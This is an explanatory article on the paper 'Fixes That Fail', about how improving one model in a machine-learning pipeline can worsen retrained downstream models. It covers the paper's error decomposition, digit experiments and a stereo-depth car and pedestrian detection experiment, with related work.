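# "Fixes That Fail" by Wu, Guo, Hannun and van der Maaten: how a better model can make a machine-learning system worse

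## What a self-defeating improvement is

A self-defeating improvement is an update to one machine-learning model that improves that model at its own task but makes another model in the same system perform worse, even after engineers retrain the second model to fit the first. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) defined the term in *Fixes That Fail* and showed by experiment that such updates occur. Engineers usually decide whether to adopt a new version of a model by measuring how well it does its own task, so they can miss damage to whatever depends on it.

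Ruihan Wu, of Cornell University, worked on *Fixes That Fail* as an intern at Facebook AI Research, alongside Chuan Guo, Awni Hannun and Laurens van der Maaten, who worked there. They presented it as a poster at NeurIPS 2021, a major machine-learning conference. A June 2021 version sorts the causes of self-defeating improvements into types, while the conference abstract describes a mathematical decomposition of the error. As of January 2026, Guo's personal web page still listed a research scientist position at the same laboratory, now Meta's Fundamental AI Research team, though the newest papers on the page date from 2024.

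### Why engineers train the models separately

A self-driving car or a virtual assistant runs on many models. One may transcribe speech, another recognize objects, and another rank the options shown to the user, and they use each other's outputs as inputs. Large systems may contain thousands of models.

In principle a company could train all these models together. The usual method for training neural networks, backpropagation, works out how much each adjustable number in a network contributed to an error and corrects it accordingly. Engineers could run that error signal from the last model back through every model that feeds it, so that the earlier models would learn to produce what the later ones need. Wu and colleagues list several reasons why this is often out of the question:

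- An outside supplier, such as a cloud provider, may own some of the models, and its customers cannot change them.
- Teams may have built the models in incompatible software, or may keep the training data in different data centers.
- The models run on different schedules. A company may update a personalization model every few hours, but retraining a large language model that often is impractical.
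- One model may have hundreds or thousands of dependants, and somebody would have to decide how much weight each one's errors deserve. New dependants also keep arriving, for instance when a service creates a model for each user who signs up.
- Backpropagation does not work through some kinds of model at all. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which engineers commonly use to pick out useful inputs from a large set, are one example.

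Separate training also tends to give each model a cleaner interface, which makes it easier for other teams to use. So each team usually trains its own model and has no direct influence on the training of the models that supply its inputs.

### The definition

Wu and colleagues describe such a system as a directed acyclic graph. Each point in the graph is a model, and an arrow from model *v* to model *w* means that *w* uses the output of *v* as input. "Acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to where it started. For example, a depth estimator, which estimates how far away things are, may have an arrow to a pedestrian detector. The depth estimator is then upstream of the detector, and the detector is downstream of it. These terms also cover indirect links, so a braking model that used the detector's output would be downstream of the depth estimator too.

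A downstream model can receive both its share of the raw data (such as the camera image) and the outputs of the models with arrows into it. So when somebody changes an upstream model, the downstream model's inputs change even if engineers keep the same test images.

Every model has a test loss, its measured error on a fixed test set for its own task, where lower is better. Suppose a team replaces the upstream model *v* with a new version *v′*. The teams downstream then retrain their models, and *w* becomes *w′*. Writing ℓ_v and ℓ_w for the test losses of the two tasks, the update is a self-defeating improvement if, for at least one downstream model *w*,

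ℓ_v(v′) ≤ ℓ_v(v)  and  ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w).

In words, the upstream model's test loss does not rise, and the test loss of some retrained downstream model does.

The test sets and loss functions stay fixed, so old and new versions are evaluated in the same way. The training data, the training algorithm and the hypothesis set (all the models that a training procedure could select, such as all linear classifiers) may change between updates, because a model's owners keep looking for better ways to build it. But Wu and colleagues have the downstream teams retrain with the same learning algorithm as before, which is routine maintenance. A team that redesigned its model from scratch might well avoid the damage.

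Three features of the definition limit what one can conclude from a case that meets it. The first inequality is not strict, so an update that leaves the upstream loss unchanged also qualifies. The second has no minimum size, so any rise in downstream loss counts, however small. Finally, the loss has to rise for only one downstream model. In the paper's driving experiment, the same update helped the car detector and hurt the pedestrian detector. Wu and colleagues introduce their work by asking whether a better model can make the whole system worse, but they define no loss for the whole system. When one part improves and another gets worse, deciding whether the system is worse off requires a separate judgment about what the parts are for.

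### Entanglement, and why retraining matters

The worry is older than machine learning. "Fixes That Fail" takes its epigraph from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who warned that whoever optimizes the components "will probably ruin the system performance." In ordinary software, a programmer can replace a sorting routine with a faster one and leave the rest of the program alone, because a specification states what the routine must return. A trained model has no such specification. Its outputs, including its mistakes, result from its training, and other models come to depend on their details. This dependence, in which changing one model changes how well others work, is called entanglement.

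Entanglement's best-known slogan, "Changing Anything Changes Everything," comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers on the work of keeping machine-learning systems running. The paper includes a warning about ensembles, which are groups of models whose answers a system combines. Ensembles often work well because their members make different mistakes. Improving one member can therefore lower the accuracy of the whole if its remaining mistakes are more strongly correlated with those of the other members.

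Suppose three classifiers vote on whether each of ten images shows a cat or a dog. The first mislabels images 1, 2 and 3, the second mislabels 4 and 5, and the third mislabels 6 and 7. No image gets more than one wrong vote, so the majority is always right. Then a new classifier that mislabels only images 4 and 6 replaces the first. It makes two mistakes instead of three, but the majority now gets both of those images wrong because another classifier also mislabels each one.

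The voting rule in this example stays the same after the change. Refitting it might recover some of the loss, a possibility that Sculley and colleagues don't address. They do write that entanglement persists when engineers fully retrain a model, but they mean that the weight the model gives to its other inputs may shift. That shift is not necessarily a loss, since the model may be making good use of a better input.

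In another of their examples, a signal always runs too high, and a model has learned to discount it. If somebody corrects the signal without telling anyone, the model goes on discounting values that are now accurate, and its predictions get worse. The failure can be hard to trace, but the model can learn the new scale once its owners retrain it. The retraining condition excludes such cases, which makes the definition narrower than the practical problem. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers," systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. The owners cannot warn users they do not know about, and those users may never retrain.

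Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, measured how better components affected a working image-captioning system. A visual detector listed words that seemed to fit the image, a language model with no access to the image turned those words into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker picked the best one. The researchers paid crowdworkers to correct one component's output at a time on 1,000 images, fed the corrections back into the running system, and had workers judge the resulting captions.

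Before any correction, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the objects in the detector's list raised the figure to 69.1%. Correcting the verbs in the list, which describe what people in the pictures were doing, lowered it to 57.1%. Correcting both gave 68.0%, slightly less than correcting the objects alone. The drop from 57.8% to 57.1% is seven captions in a thousand, and Nushi and colleagues give no margin of error, so it is safer to conclude that correcting the verbs didn't help than that it made the captions worse. Even that is surprising, because the corrections gave the system accurate information.

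The cause was a later component, the language model. It had learned which word sequences were likely, and it often could not build a sensible sentence around a corrected verb. For example, it produced "A woman holding an office." In another case, the detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Removing that mistake made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error, meaning that improving a component does not guarantee a better system. When workers corrected all three components, 86.9% of the captions were satisfactory.

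However, they did not retrain any component. The language model in the experiment had been trained on lists containing the old detector's mistakes, and these figures do not show whether it would have adapted after training on corrected lists.

Related research examines how an update affects the people and programs that rely on the old version. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, measured how many of the old model's correct answers the new model also gets right, and how many of the new model's mistakes the old model also made. Yan (2021), in *Positive Congruent Training*, uses the term "negative flip" for an example that the old model classified correctly and the new one does not. Even when the new model performs better on average, negative flips can break the processing that other programmers have built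 on the model, so companies update trained models only occasionally.

Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary finance department that scans receipts with a character-recognition model and checks the names against a list of known fakes, such as "G00gle" with two zeros. The researchers trained a recognition model on a small, clean set of characters, then retrained it on a set five times as large. In the larger set, a quarter of the labels for certain look-alike characters were wrong, as might happen when people label in a hurry. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but accuracy on the digit 0 fell from 89% to 10%.

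The new model misread 11% of the characters that the old model had read correctly. Srivastava and colleagues used the accuracy on each character to estimate how often the system would misread at least one character of a listed name and so let the fake through. The estimate rose from 55% to 86.4% for "Nlke," with an l in place of the i, and from 85.3% to 99.01% for "G00gle." These estimates are for a simulated system and assume that a character is equally hard to read in every font and that the list of fakes stays fixed. A department that knew about the update could have added the misread spellings to the list, at the risk of flagging genuine receipts from Google.

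In the same study, Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple credit-risk model repeatedly on identical data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Average accuracy was 70.5%, with a spread of 0.86 points between runs, and between any two versions, about one in twenty of the first version's correct answers became mistakes in the second. Because test losses vary a little by chance, a single small rise in downstream loss is weak evidence of a self-defeating improvement under the 2021 definition. Distinguishing one from chance variation requires repeated training runs.

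The losses in all three earlier papers could be explained as a mismatch between a new part and old ones that will pass once the old ones have adjusted. Wu and colleagues test this explanation by counting an improvement as self-defeating only if the system is still worse after the old parts have been retrained. They acknowledge that such losses had been seen before. In 2019, Simon Kornblith and colleagues reported that some training techniques make image classifiers more accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, but make the features those classifiers extract less useful for other recognition tasks. Wu and colleagues extended such observations into a general definition for systems of any shape, and then asked what could cause a loss that retraining does not repair. Although a downstream model can learn to use a new kind of output, it cannot recover information that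 the upstream model no longer passes on.

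## How the paper divides the causes

Retraining may fail to repair a downstream model because the new upstream output no longer contains information the downstream task needs. Even if the information is there, the downstream team's kind of model may be unable to use it in its new form, or to learn to use it from the examples the team has. Wu and colleagues separate these causes by writing the downstream model's loss as a sum of parts.

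### One upstream and one downstream model

Take an upstream model *v* and a downstream model *w* that receives the output of *v* and nothing else. Write w ∘ v for the two models run in sequence, and L(w ∘ v) for their expected loss on the downstream task, which is the average over all the cases the system might meet. The test loss is an estimate of this average. Three other losses serve as reference points:

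- L_min is the lowest loss that any model could reach by working directly from the raw input. It is often above zero, because some cases are ambiguous. A badly blurred digit might be a 1 or a 7.
- L(w_best ∘ v) is the loss of the best possible downstream model of any kind that works from the output of *v*.
- L(w_set ∘ v) is the loss of the best downstream model in the team's hypothesis set.

The decomposition is then

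L(w ∘ v) − L_min = [L(w_best ∘ v) − L_min] + [L(w_set ∘ v) − L(w_best ∘ v)] + [L(w ∘ v) − L(w_set ∘ v)].

The left side is the downstream model's excess loss, which a better system could in principle avoid. The first bracket is the upstream error, which remains because even the best possible downstream model must work from the output of *v*. The second is the downstream approximation error, which arises because the best downstream model lies outside the hypothesis set. The third is the downstream estimation error, which arises because training on limited data does not find the best model in the set. It also includes any loss from stopping training too early.

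The brackets add up to the left side because L(w_best ∘ v) and L(w_set ∘ v) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. None of the brackets can be negative, because each step adds a restriction.

The approximation and estimation terms come from classical learning theory, which uses them to describe a single model. The upstream error extends this scheme to a model that depends on another. *Bias/Variance Is Not the Same as Approximation/Estimation* shows that the classical decomposition differs from the one into bias and variance, though some writers equate the two.

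L_min depends only on the downstream task, so an update to *v* cannot change it. Any change in the downstream loss must therefore equal the sum of the changes in the three terms. In the following invented example, a team replaces its upstream model and retrains the downstream one:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error | 5% | 5% |
| Best possible downstream model | 8% | 6% |
| Best model in the hypothesis set | 10% | 12% |
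| Learned model | 12% | 14% |
| Upstream error | 3 | 1 |
| Downstream approximation error | 2 | 6 |
| Downstream estimation error | 2 | 2 |

The excess loss rises from 7 points to 9, although the upstream error has fallen. The new upstream model passes on more of what the task requires, but the downstream team's kind of model uses it less well. If the team considered a wider range of models, it might get below the old 12%.

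### Upstream error

Wu and colleagues illustrate a rise in upstream error with an upstream model that learns to tell cats from dogs and a downstream model that has to identify dog breeds from its output. The upstream model can get better at its own task by treating all dogs alike, but then its output contains less information about breed, or none if the output is only the word "dog."

"Fixes That Fail" gives two reasons why better upstream training might discard useful information. The first is loss mismatch, where the two tasks penalize mistakes differently, so a mistake that barely raises the upstream loss may greatly raise the downstream loss. The second is distribution mismatch, where the upstream team trains and tests its model on a different mix of cases from the one that matters downstream. The two overlap, and the cats and dogs example could be described either way.

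The June 2021 version of the paper includes an experiment on each cause, using digits from photographs of house numbers. For loss mismatch, the upstream model took an image of a 1, 3, 7 or 9 and estimated the digit's value as a number, with squared error as its loss. The researchers kept a fixed set of correctly labeled images and added more and more images with unreliable labels. In the added images, a 1 was equally likely to be labeled 1 or 3, and the researchers mixed up 7 and 9 in the same way.

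These extra images improved the upstream model because they helped it tell low digits from high ones, and a model that predicts 2 for every 1 and every 3 is off by only one. But the downstream model had to identify the exact digit from the upstream model's single-number output, and its error rate rose. The downstream model was a small neural network with 128 hidden units, which can draw many boundaries along a line of numbers, so the rise is unlikely to be due to a lack of suitable models in its hypothesis set.

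To study distribution mismatch, the researchers trained an upstream model to separate the digits 0, 1, 4, 7 and 9 from the other five, and a downstream model to tell 1 from 7 using the upstream model's features. As they raised the upstream model's share of the training data from 10% to 100%, the upstream test loss fell but the downstream loss rose. Because 1 and 7 are in the same upstream class, the upstream model can do well by giving them the same features. The downstream loss varied widely across the 40 runs. Wu and colleagues suggest that merging the two digits in this way is enough for a perfect upstream score but may not be necessary, so some runs may have merged them more than others.

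Transfer learning, in which engineers reuse a network trained for one task on another, provides evidence from larger models. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), Kornblith, Shlens and Le trained 16 network designs on ImageNet with the same settings, then trained a linear classifier on each network's features for each of 12 other image collections. Accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on the other collections had a correlation of 0.99, so a better upstream model usually did help.

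However, the correlation was low and not statistically significant among networks that other engineers had released. Those engineers had used different regularizers, techniques meant to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Kornblith and colleagues identified four common training choices, including two regularizers called label smoothing and dropout, that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%. Together, these choices affected transfer accuracy about as much as switching from the worst of the 16 networks to the best.

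In a follow-up study, *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues looked for the cause by training the same network with nine different objectives. One of them, cosine softmax, raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.9%. But a linear classifier that used the network's features to identify makes and models of car was 36.7% accurate, compared with 60.3% for the standard objective. The objectives that did better on ImageNet made the features of images in the same class more alike. This helps to separate the ImageNet classes but removes differences within a class that other tasks rely on.

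The gap on cars disappeared when the researchers continued training the whole network on the car images, and both versions reached 91.3%. But this changes the upstream model, which downstream teams in Wu and colleagues' setting usually cannot do.

Strictly speaking, much of the drop from 60.3% to 36.7% may belong to the two terms other than upstream error. Upstream error assumes the best possible downstream model, and a linear classifier is not that model. A second kind of classifier, which labels an image by finding the most similar ones in the training set, also did worse on cars (19.0% instead of 28.9%), so the problem was not confined to linear classifiers. Even so, the features are long lists of precise numbers, and two different cars will rarely produce exactly the same list, so the best possible model could in principle use the smallest difference to tell them apart.

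For the same reason, it matters that *w* receives only the output of *v*. If it also received the raw input, the best possible *w* could ignore *v*, and the upstream error would always be zero.

### Downstream approximation and estimation error

Wu and colleagues illustrate a rise in approximation error with a linear classifier, which can separate two classes only with a straight boundary. An upstream update may leave the classes as distinguishable as before but rearrange them so that no straight boundary separates them.

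An invented example shows how this can happen even when the upstream model becomes perfect. The upstream model scores the ripeness of fruit, and the correct scores are 1 for unripe, 2 for ripe and 3 for overripe. The three kinds are equally common. The old model scores unripe and overripe fruit correctly but gives ripe fruit a 4. A downstream sorter has to pick out the ripe fruit, and its hypothesis set contains only rules with one cut-off. With the old model's scores, the rule "accept anything above 3.5" works perfectly.

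Then the upstream team corrects the mistake, and ripe fruit scores 2. No single cut-off can now separate the ripe fruit, because its score lies between those of the other two kinds. The sorter therefore misjudges at least one fruit in three. The upstream error stays at zero, because the rule "accept exactly 2" would sort the fruit perfectly, so all of the damage is approximation error.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with the house-number digits, where both models had the task of recognizing all ten digits. As they added layers to the part of the upstream network that sat on top of its features during training, the features of each digit clustered more tightly. The upstream test loss, which measured how often an image's nearest neighbor among the features belonged to a different digit, fell steadily, but the error of a linear downstream classifier rose. Wu and colleagues think a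 larger downstream hypothesis set would probably solve the problem.

A larger hypothesis set can increase estimation error. A quadratic rule could repair the sorter by accepting all fruit with scores between two cut-offs, but the sorter would then have to learn two values instead of one. With few examples, training may put them in the wrong place. Wu and colleagues illustrate such an increase with a quadratic classifier trained on only six examples. Its hypothesis set contains a better boundary for the new upstream outputs than the one training finds.

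*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) gives an example with real models. It compares 169 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features, by training linear classifiers on the features. With all of ImageNet's labeled training images, the classifier reached 76% accuracy using an encoder called SwAV and 74% using another called MSN. With only three labeled images per class, it reached 37% with SwAV and 63% with MSN.

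A team that moved from MSN to SwAV would therefore gain a little if it had plenty of labels and lose a lot if it had few. The upstream and approximation errors do not depend on the number of downstream examples, so the reversal must come from estimation error. This shows that the same replacement can help one downstream team and hurt another with the same task and the same kind of model. It is not itself a self-defeating improvement, because the two encoders learned by different methods and neither is an update of the other. Dubois and colleagues found that, across the best recent encoders, error from the classifier's limited training data had become the largest component.

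### Two upstream models

When two upstream models, *u* and *v*, supply the same downstream model, the upstream error itself has two parts:

L(w_best ∘ (u, v)) − L_min = [L(w_best ∘ (u_best, v)) − L_min] + [L(w_best ∘ (u, v)) − L(w_best ∘ (u_best, v))].

u_best is the best partner for *v*, and w_best is the best possible downstream model for whichever pair supplies its input. The first bracket is the error that remains when *v* is paired with u_best. The second is the upstream compatibility error, which arises because *u* is not u_best. The approximation and estimation errors follow as before.

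The split is informative only if the choice of u_best is limited. If u_best could be any function, it could compute the answer to the downstream task, and the downstream model would not need *v*.

For an invented example, suppose the cases fall into six equally common groups, and all three models are trying to predict the same label:

| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
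| Correct label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *v* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old *u* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New *u* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The old *u* is right on four of the six groups, and one of them is the only group that *v* misses. A downstream model that answers 1 whenever *u* or *v* does is right on all six. The new *u* is a copy of *v* and is right on five groups. Both models now give the same answers for group 3 as for groups 4, 5 and 6, so no downstream rule can tell group 3 from those three. The best rule is right on five groups, and the compatibility error rises from zero to one sixth. Refitting the downstream model cannot help here, although refitting the voting rule might have helped in the example based on Sculley and colleagues' warning.

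This example works only because the new *u* still makes a mistake. If it made none, the downstream model could copy its answers and be right every time, since the two models share a target. Making an upstream model perfect can raise the compatibility error only if its target differs from the downstream model's.

Wu and colleagues' experiment with images of the digits 1, 6 and 7 meets that condition. One upstream model, *u*, classified each image as 7 or not 7, and the other, *v*, classified it as 1 or not 1. The downstream model had to separate 6 from the other two digits, and the best rule was to output 6 only if *u* output "not 7" and *v* output "not 1".

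The researchers then swapped the labels 1 and 7 on the hardest training images, so that both upstream models learned to confuse the two digits. This did little harm downstream, because when both models mistook a 1 for a 7, *u* classified it as a 7 and the downstream model correctly ruled out a 6. If only *u* is repaired, it correctly classifies the image as not a 7, while *v* still wrongly classifies it as not a 1. The two models give the same answers for a real 6. The downstream loss rose when either upstream model improved without the other, and fell to almost its lowest possible level when both became accurate. So the harm from this kind of self-defeating improvement may end when the second team updates its model.

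*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), gives some reason for concern that better models tend to work less well in combination with other models. The researchers examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing at random among the wrong options would produce 33%. In the researchers' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their mistakes about 13 percentage points more often than two average models, even if they come from different companies.

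A company that upgrades one of two language models may therefore lose some of the variety that made the pair useful. However, Kim and colleagues counted agreement only on questions that both models got wrong. More accurate models get fewer questions wrong, so two better models can agree more often when both are wrong and still both be wrong less often. The researchers also did not train a downstream model to combine such pairs, so their figures do not show how often an upgrade makes a combined system worse.

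### Using the decomposition on a real system

The equations account exactly for the loss under every update, whether it helps or harms, which limits their use as a warning. They do not include the upstream model's loss on its own task, so engineers cannot predict from an improvement in that loss which terms will rise or by how much. To find out, engineers have to connect the new model to the downstream task.

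Even then, they can directly measure only one of the four losses, that of the learned model. They can approximate the best model in the hypothesis set by training on much more data, if they have it. The best possible downstream model is harder to find. Wu and colleagues could work it out for the digits 1, 6 and 7 because the two upstream models gave yes-or-no answers, which left only four combinations to find the best response to. They could not have done this for features made up of hundreds of numbers.

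The lowest possible error is also uncertain. One way to estimate it is to ask many people to label each image and treat their disagreement as a measure of how ambiguous the image is. If 45 of 50 people choose one of two labels, even the best model would be expected to get about one in ten such images wrong. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, show that this estimate can be too high. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it exceeded the error of an existing network, which was wrong on only 0.05% of the test images. The people had labeled shrunken photographs, while the original labels reflected the full-size versions. Ushio and colleagues offer a correction that works if the people's answers at least rank the images correctly by how likely each is to belong to one class.

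An engineer who wants to explain a rise in downstream loss doesn't need to know the lowest possible error, because it is the same before and after the update. The comparison still depends on the loss of the best possible downstream model that uses the upstream model's output. Asking people to label the images won't reveal this loss, because they never see that output.

Dubois and colleagues avoid the problem by combining terms into one "representation usability" error, which covers both information that an encoder has lost and information that a linear classifier cannot use. They can estimate this error from ordinary training runs. They also point out that comparing the same losses in a different order would give a different decomposition. The share of a loss that engineers attribute to each cause therefore depends partly on the method they choose.

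A simpler test is to train a much larger downstream model on the new upstream output. If the larger model recovers the lost performance, the output contained the necessary information and the original model's hypothesis set was too narrow. If it doesn't, the engineers still don't know whether the information is missing or training failed to produce a model that uses it.

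## The experiment on detecting cars and pedestrians

The digit experiments used small tasks built to produce one kind of error at a time. For a more realistic case, Wu and colleagues tested a system that a self-driving car might use to find cars and pedestrians. They replaced the model that estimates distances, retrained the detectors that depend on it, and found that most detection scores fell.

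### From two images to a detection

Many self-driving cars measure distance with LiDAR, a laser sensor that produces a point cloud, which is a set of points in 3D space. These sensors are expensive. Wang, Chao and colleagues (2018), in *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation*, proposed computing a similar point cloud from ordinary camera images, so that engineers could reuse detectors designed for LiDAR. Wu and colleagues' system works the same way:

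1. Two cameras, mounted side by side, photograph the scene at the same moment.
2. A neural network called PSMNet estimates the disparity of every pixel in the left image, meaning how far the same spot has shifted in the right image.
3. A fixed formula converts each disparity into a depth (the distance from the camera) and places the pixel at the matching point in 3D space. Nothing in this step is learned. The researchers then trim the cloud by discarding points more than a meter above the camera.
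4. One model uses the images and the point cloud to draw 3D boxes around cars. A separate model does the same for pedestrians.

PSMNet is upstream of the two detectors. Wu and colleagues tried two designs for each detector, Frustum PointNet and Point-RCNN. Frustum PointNet first finds objects in the flat image and then examines the points in the wedge of space behind each one. Point-RCNN looks for objects directly in the point cloud.

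### Why the training loss favors near or far points

The formula in step 3 is

depth = *f* × *b* / disparity,

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels and *b* is the distance between the cameras. The experiment used KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded in the German city of Karlsruhe. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-LiDAR++*, give typical KITTI values of 721 pixels and 0.54 meters, which multiply to about 389. An object 5 meters away therefore shifts by about 78 pixels between the two images, and an object 50 meters away by only about 8.

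When the shift is that small, a small mistake in it matters a lot. For small errors,

depth error ≈ depth² / (*f* × *b*) × disparity error.

You et al. calculate that a one-pixel error misplaces an object 5 meters away by about 0.1 meters and an object 50 meters away by 5.8 meters, which is longer than most cars.

Training a network to minimize disparity error penalizes a one-pixel mistake equally at any distance. Training on depth error makes the penalty grow with the square of the distance, so the same mistake counts 16 times as much at 40 meters as at 10. Training on depth error therefore gives distant points more weight relative to near ones than training on disparity error does.

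Wu and colleagues trained PSMNet both ways. The old model was the depth-trained one, and the update replaced it with the disparity-trained one. Their upstream test loss was the average disparity error, in pixels:

| Distance from camera | Depth-trained (old) | Disparity-trained (new) |
|---|---|---|
| All distances | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Under 20 m | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| 20 to 40 m | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| Over 40 m | 1.12 | 1.20 |

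(The paper's caption for these figures has the two models the wrong way round, but its main text agrees with the figures.)

The new model is better only within 20 meters. It is still better overall because most of the measured points, roughly four in five judging from the averages, are close to the camera. In terms of depth, the new model is about 3 centimeters more accurate at 10 meters and about 33 centimeters less accurate at 40 meters.

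### The detection scores

Wu and colleagues scored the detectors by average precision. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and a box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is high enough. Intersection over union is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. Boxes for cars needed at least 0.7, and boxes for pedestrians at least 0.5. These thresholds are demanding. For a car 4 meters long, a box of exactly the right size fails if it is more than about 70 centimeters too far forward or back.

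Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision averages precision over different levels of recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The bird's-eye version compares boxes as seen from above, ignoring height.

The detectors were trained on pedestrians at every distance, but the pedestrian scores cover only those within 20 meters. The last column shows the scores when the true disparities replace the model's estimates.

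| Detector | Score | Depth-trained (old) | Disparity-trained (new) | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 3D | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| | Bird's-eye | 50.34 | 49.30 | 78.43 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 3D | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| | Bird's-eye | 43.79 | 42.77 | 67.35 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 3D | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| | Bird's-eye | 38.51 | 31.47 | 63.00 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 3D | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
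| | Bird's-eye | 50.49 | 48.29 | 65.92 |

Seven of the eight scores fell, and the other barely changed. The car scores fell by about one point each, which is small compared with the gap of 22 to 29 points between either depth model and the true disparities. Point-RCNN's pedestrian scores fell by about seven points, by far the largest change.

### The explanations for cars and for pedestrians

Wu and colleagues think the car scores fell because of a rise in upstream error, the loss that remains even with the best possible detector. Most cars are fairly far away, where the new model's disparities are less accurate, so the point cloud gives the detector poorer information about them.

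This can't explain the pedestrian scores, because within 20 meters the new model is more accurate. Distant pedestrians became noisier in the new point clouds, and Wu and colleagues suggest that training on them made the detector worse at recognizing pedestrians in general. That would explain why it did worse even on nearby pedestrians, whose point clouds had improved.

To test this, the researchers trained the pedestrian detectors again without any pedestrians more than 20 meters away. The 3D scores were as follows:

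| Detector | Training pedestrians | Depth-trained (old) | Disparity-trained (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | All distances | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Point-RCNN | Within 20 m | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Frustum PointNet | All distances | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Frustum PointNet | Within 20 m | 44.10 | 46.14 |

Both detectors did better with the new depth model than with the old one when the only pedestrians in the training data were nearby. The bird's-eye scores also rose, from 34.09 to 38.83 for Point-RCNN and from 51.84 to 53.99 for Frustum PointNet.

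For Point-RCNN, however, part of this reversal comes from the old system getting worse. Leaving out distant pedestrians raised its score by 6.56 points with the new depth model but lowered it by 3.89 points with the old one. With both the new depth model and this repair, Point-RCNN scored 34.20, just below the original system's 34.42. The same two changes raised Frustum PointNet's score by about three points.

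The fall in the old system's score may support the explanation, since distant pedestrians could be useful examples when their point clouds are less noisy. But these examples did not help Frustum PointNet, which did slightly better without them even with the old depth model.

The Point-RCNN detector that scored 34.20 has the same design as the one that scored 27.64, so both belong to the same hypothesis set. That set therefore contained a better detector for nearby pedestrians than training had produced. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to approximation or estimation error without choosing between them, but by their definitions these 6.56 points are estimation error. The cause would be the wrong mix of training examples rather than too few of them.

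That reasoning assumes the two detectors differed only in their training examples, which is not certain. An earlier version of the paper reports identical scores for the detectors trained at all distances, but describes their point clouds as untrimmed, unlike those in its main experiment. If that description is right, the trimming may explain some of the difference.

### How reliable the results are

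Unlike in the digit experiments, Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for the driving system. In *Is Pseudo-Lidar needed for Monocular 3D Object detection?*, Park, Ambrus and colleagues trained a car detector four times, and its bird's-eye score on KITTI varied by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Their detector was a different one that used a single camera, so this is only a rough guide, but differences of about one point could easily be chance. All four car scores fell, but this is weak evidence of a real effect because they come from just two detector designs and one pair of depth models. The seven-point drop for pedestrians is less likely to be chance, although pedestrian scores may vary more than car scores.

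The car result has better support from *Pseudo-LiDAR++*, which had already compared the two training losses. When You and colleagues switched PSMNet from disparity error to depth error, Point-RCNN's 3D score for cars of moderate difficulty rose from 44.9 to 46.8, and its bird's-eye score rose from 56.0 to 61.9. The scores for easy and hard cars rose too. Wu and colleagues made the opposite switch, and their car scores fell.

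The figures from You and colleagues fit less neatly with the idea that distance explains everything. The 3D score rose by 3.2 points for easy cars and only 1.4 points for hard ones, although Wang and colleagues note that easy cars are generally within 30 meters. Hard cars are often partly hidden, so better depth estimates may help less with them. Noisy distant examples may also spoil the training of car detectors, which would make some of the loss on cars a downstream error. Wu and colleagues could have tested this by training a car detector on nearby cars alone, but they did not.

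Wu et al. inferred, but did not measure, the error terms for both detectors. They used the disparity errors at different distances and, for pedestrians, the second round of training. They give the same account of noisy distant pedestrians in both versions of the paper but classify the problem differently. In the earlier version, they attribute the same pedestrian scores to loss mismatch. They treat loss mismatch as a source of upstream error in the later version, yet there they conclude that upstream error probably fell.

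The term "upstream error" is also hard to apply to this system. The detectors receive the camera images as well as the point cloud, so the best possible detector could ignore PSMNet, and the upstream error would, strictly speaking, be zero. The explanation for cars makes sense only if "best possible" means the best detector that relies on the point cloud for depth.

The images used for testing raise a separate objection. Wu and colleagues used the usual division of KITTI's 7,481 labeled images, with 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. In *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?*, Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues found that published single-camera systems had used depth models trained on 1,226 of the validation images, which made their validation scores too high. When Simonelli and colleagues retrained a depth model only on images taken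 more than 200 meters from any detection image, the gap between validation and official test scores shrank but remained unusually large. They concluded that validation scores could not be used to compare these systems fairly with others.

This overlap probably does not affect the driving experiment. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with the released two-camera version of PSMNet and retrained it on the 3,712 training images, as You and colleagues did. Wu and colleagues don't list the images they used to train their depth models, but if they followed the same division, they avoided the overlap. They also compared two versions of one system, so a bias that raised both scores equally would not change which was higher.

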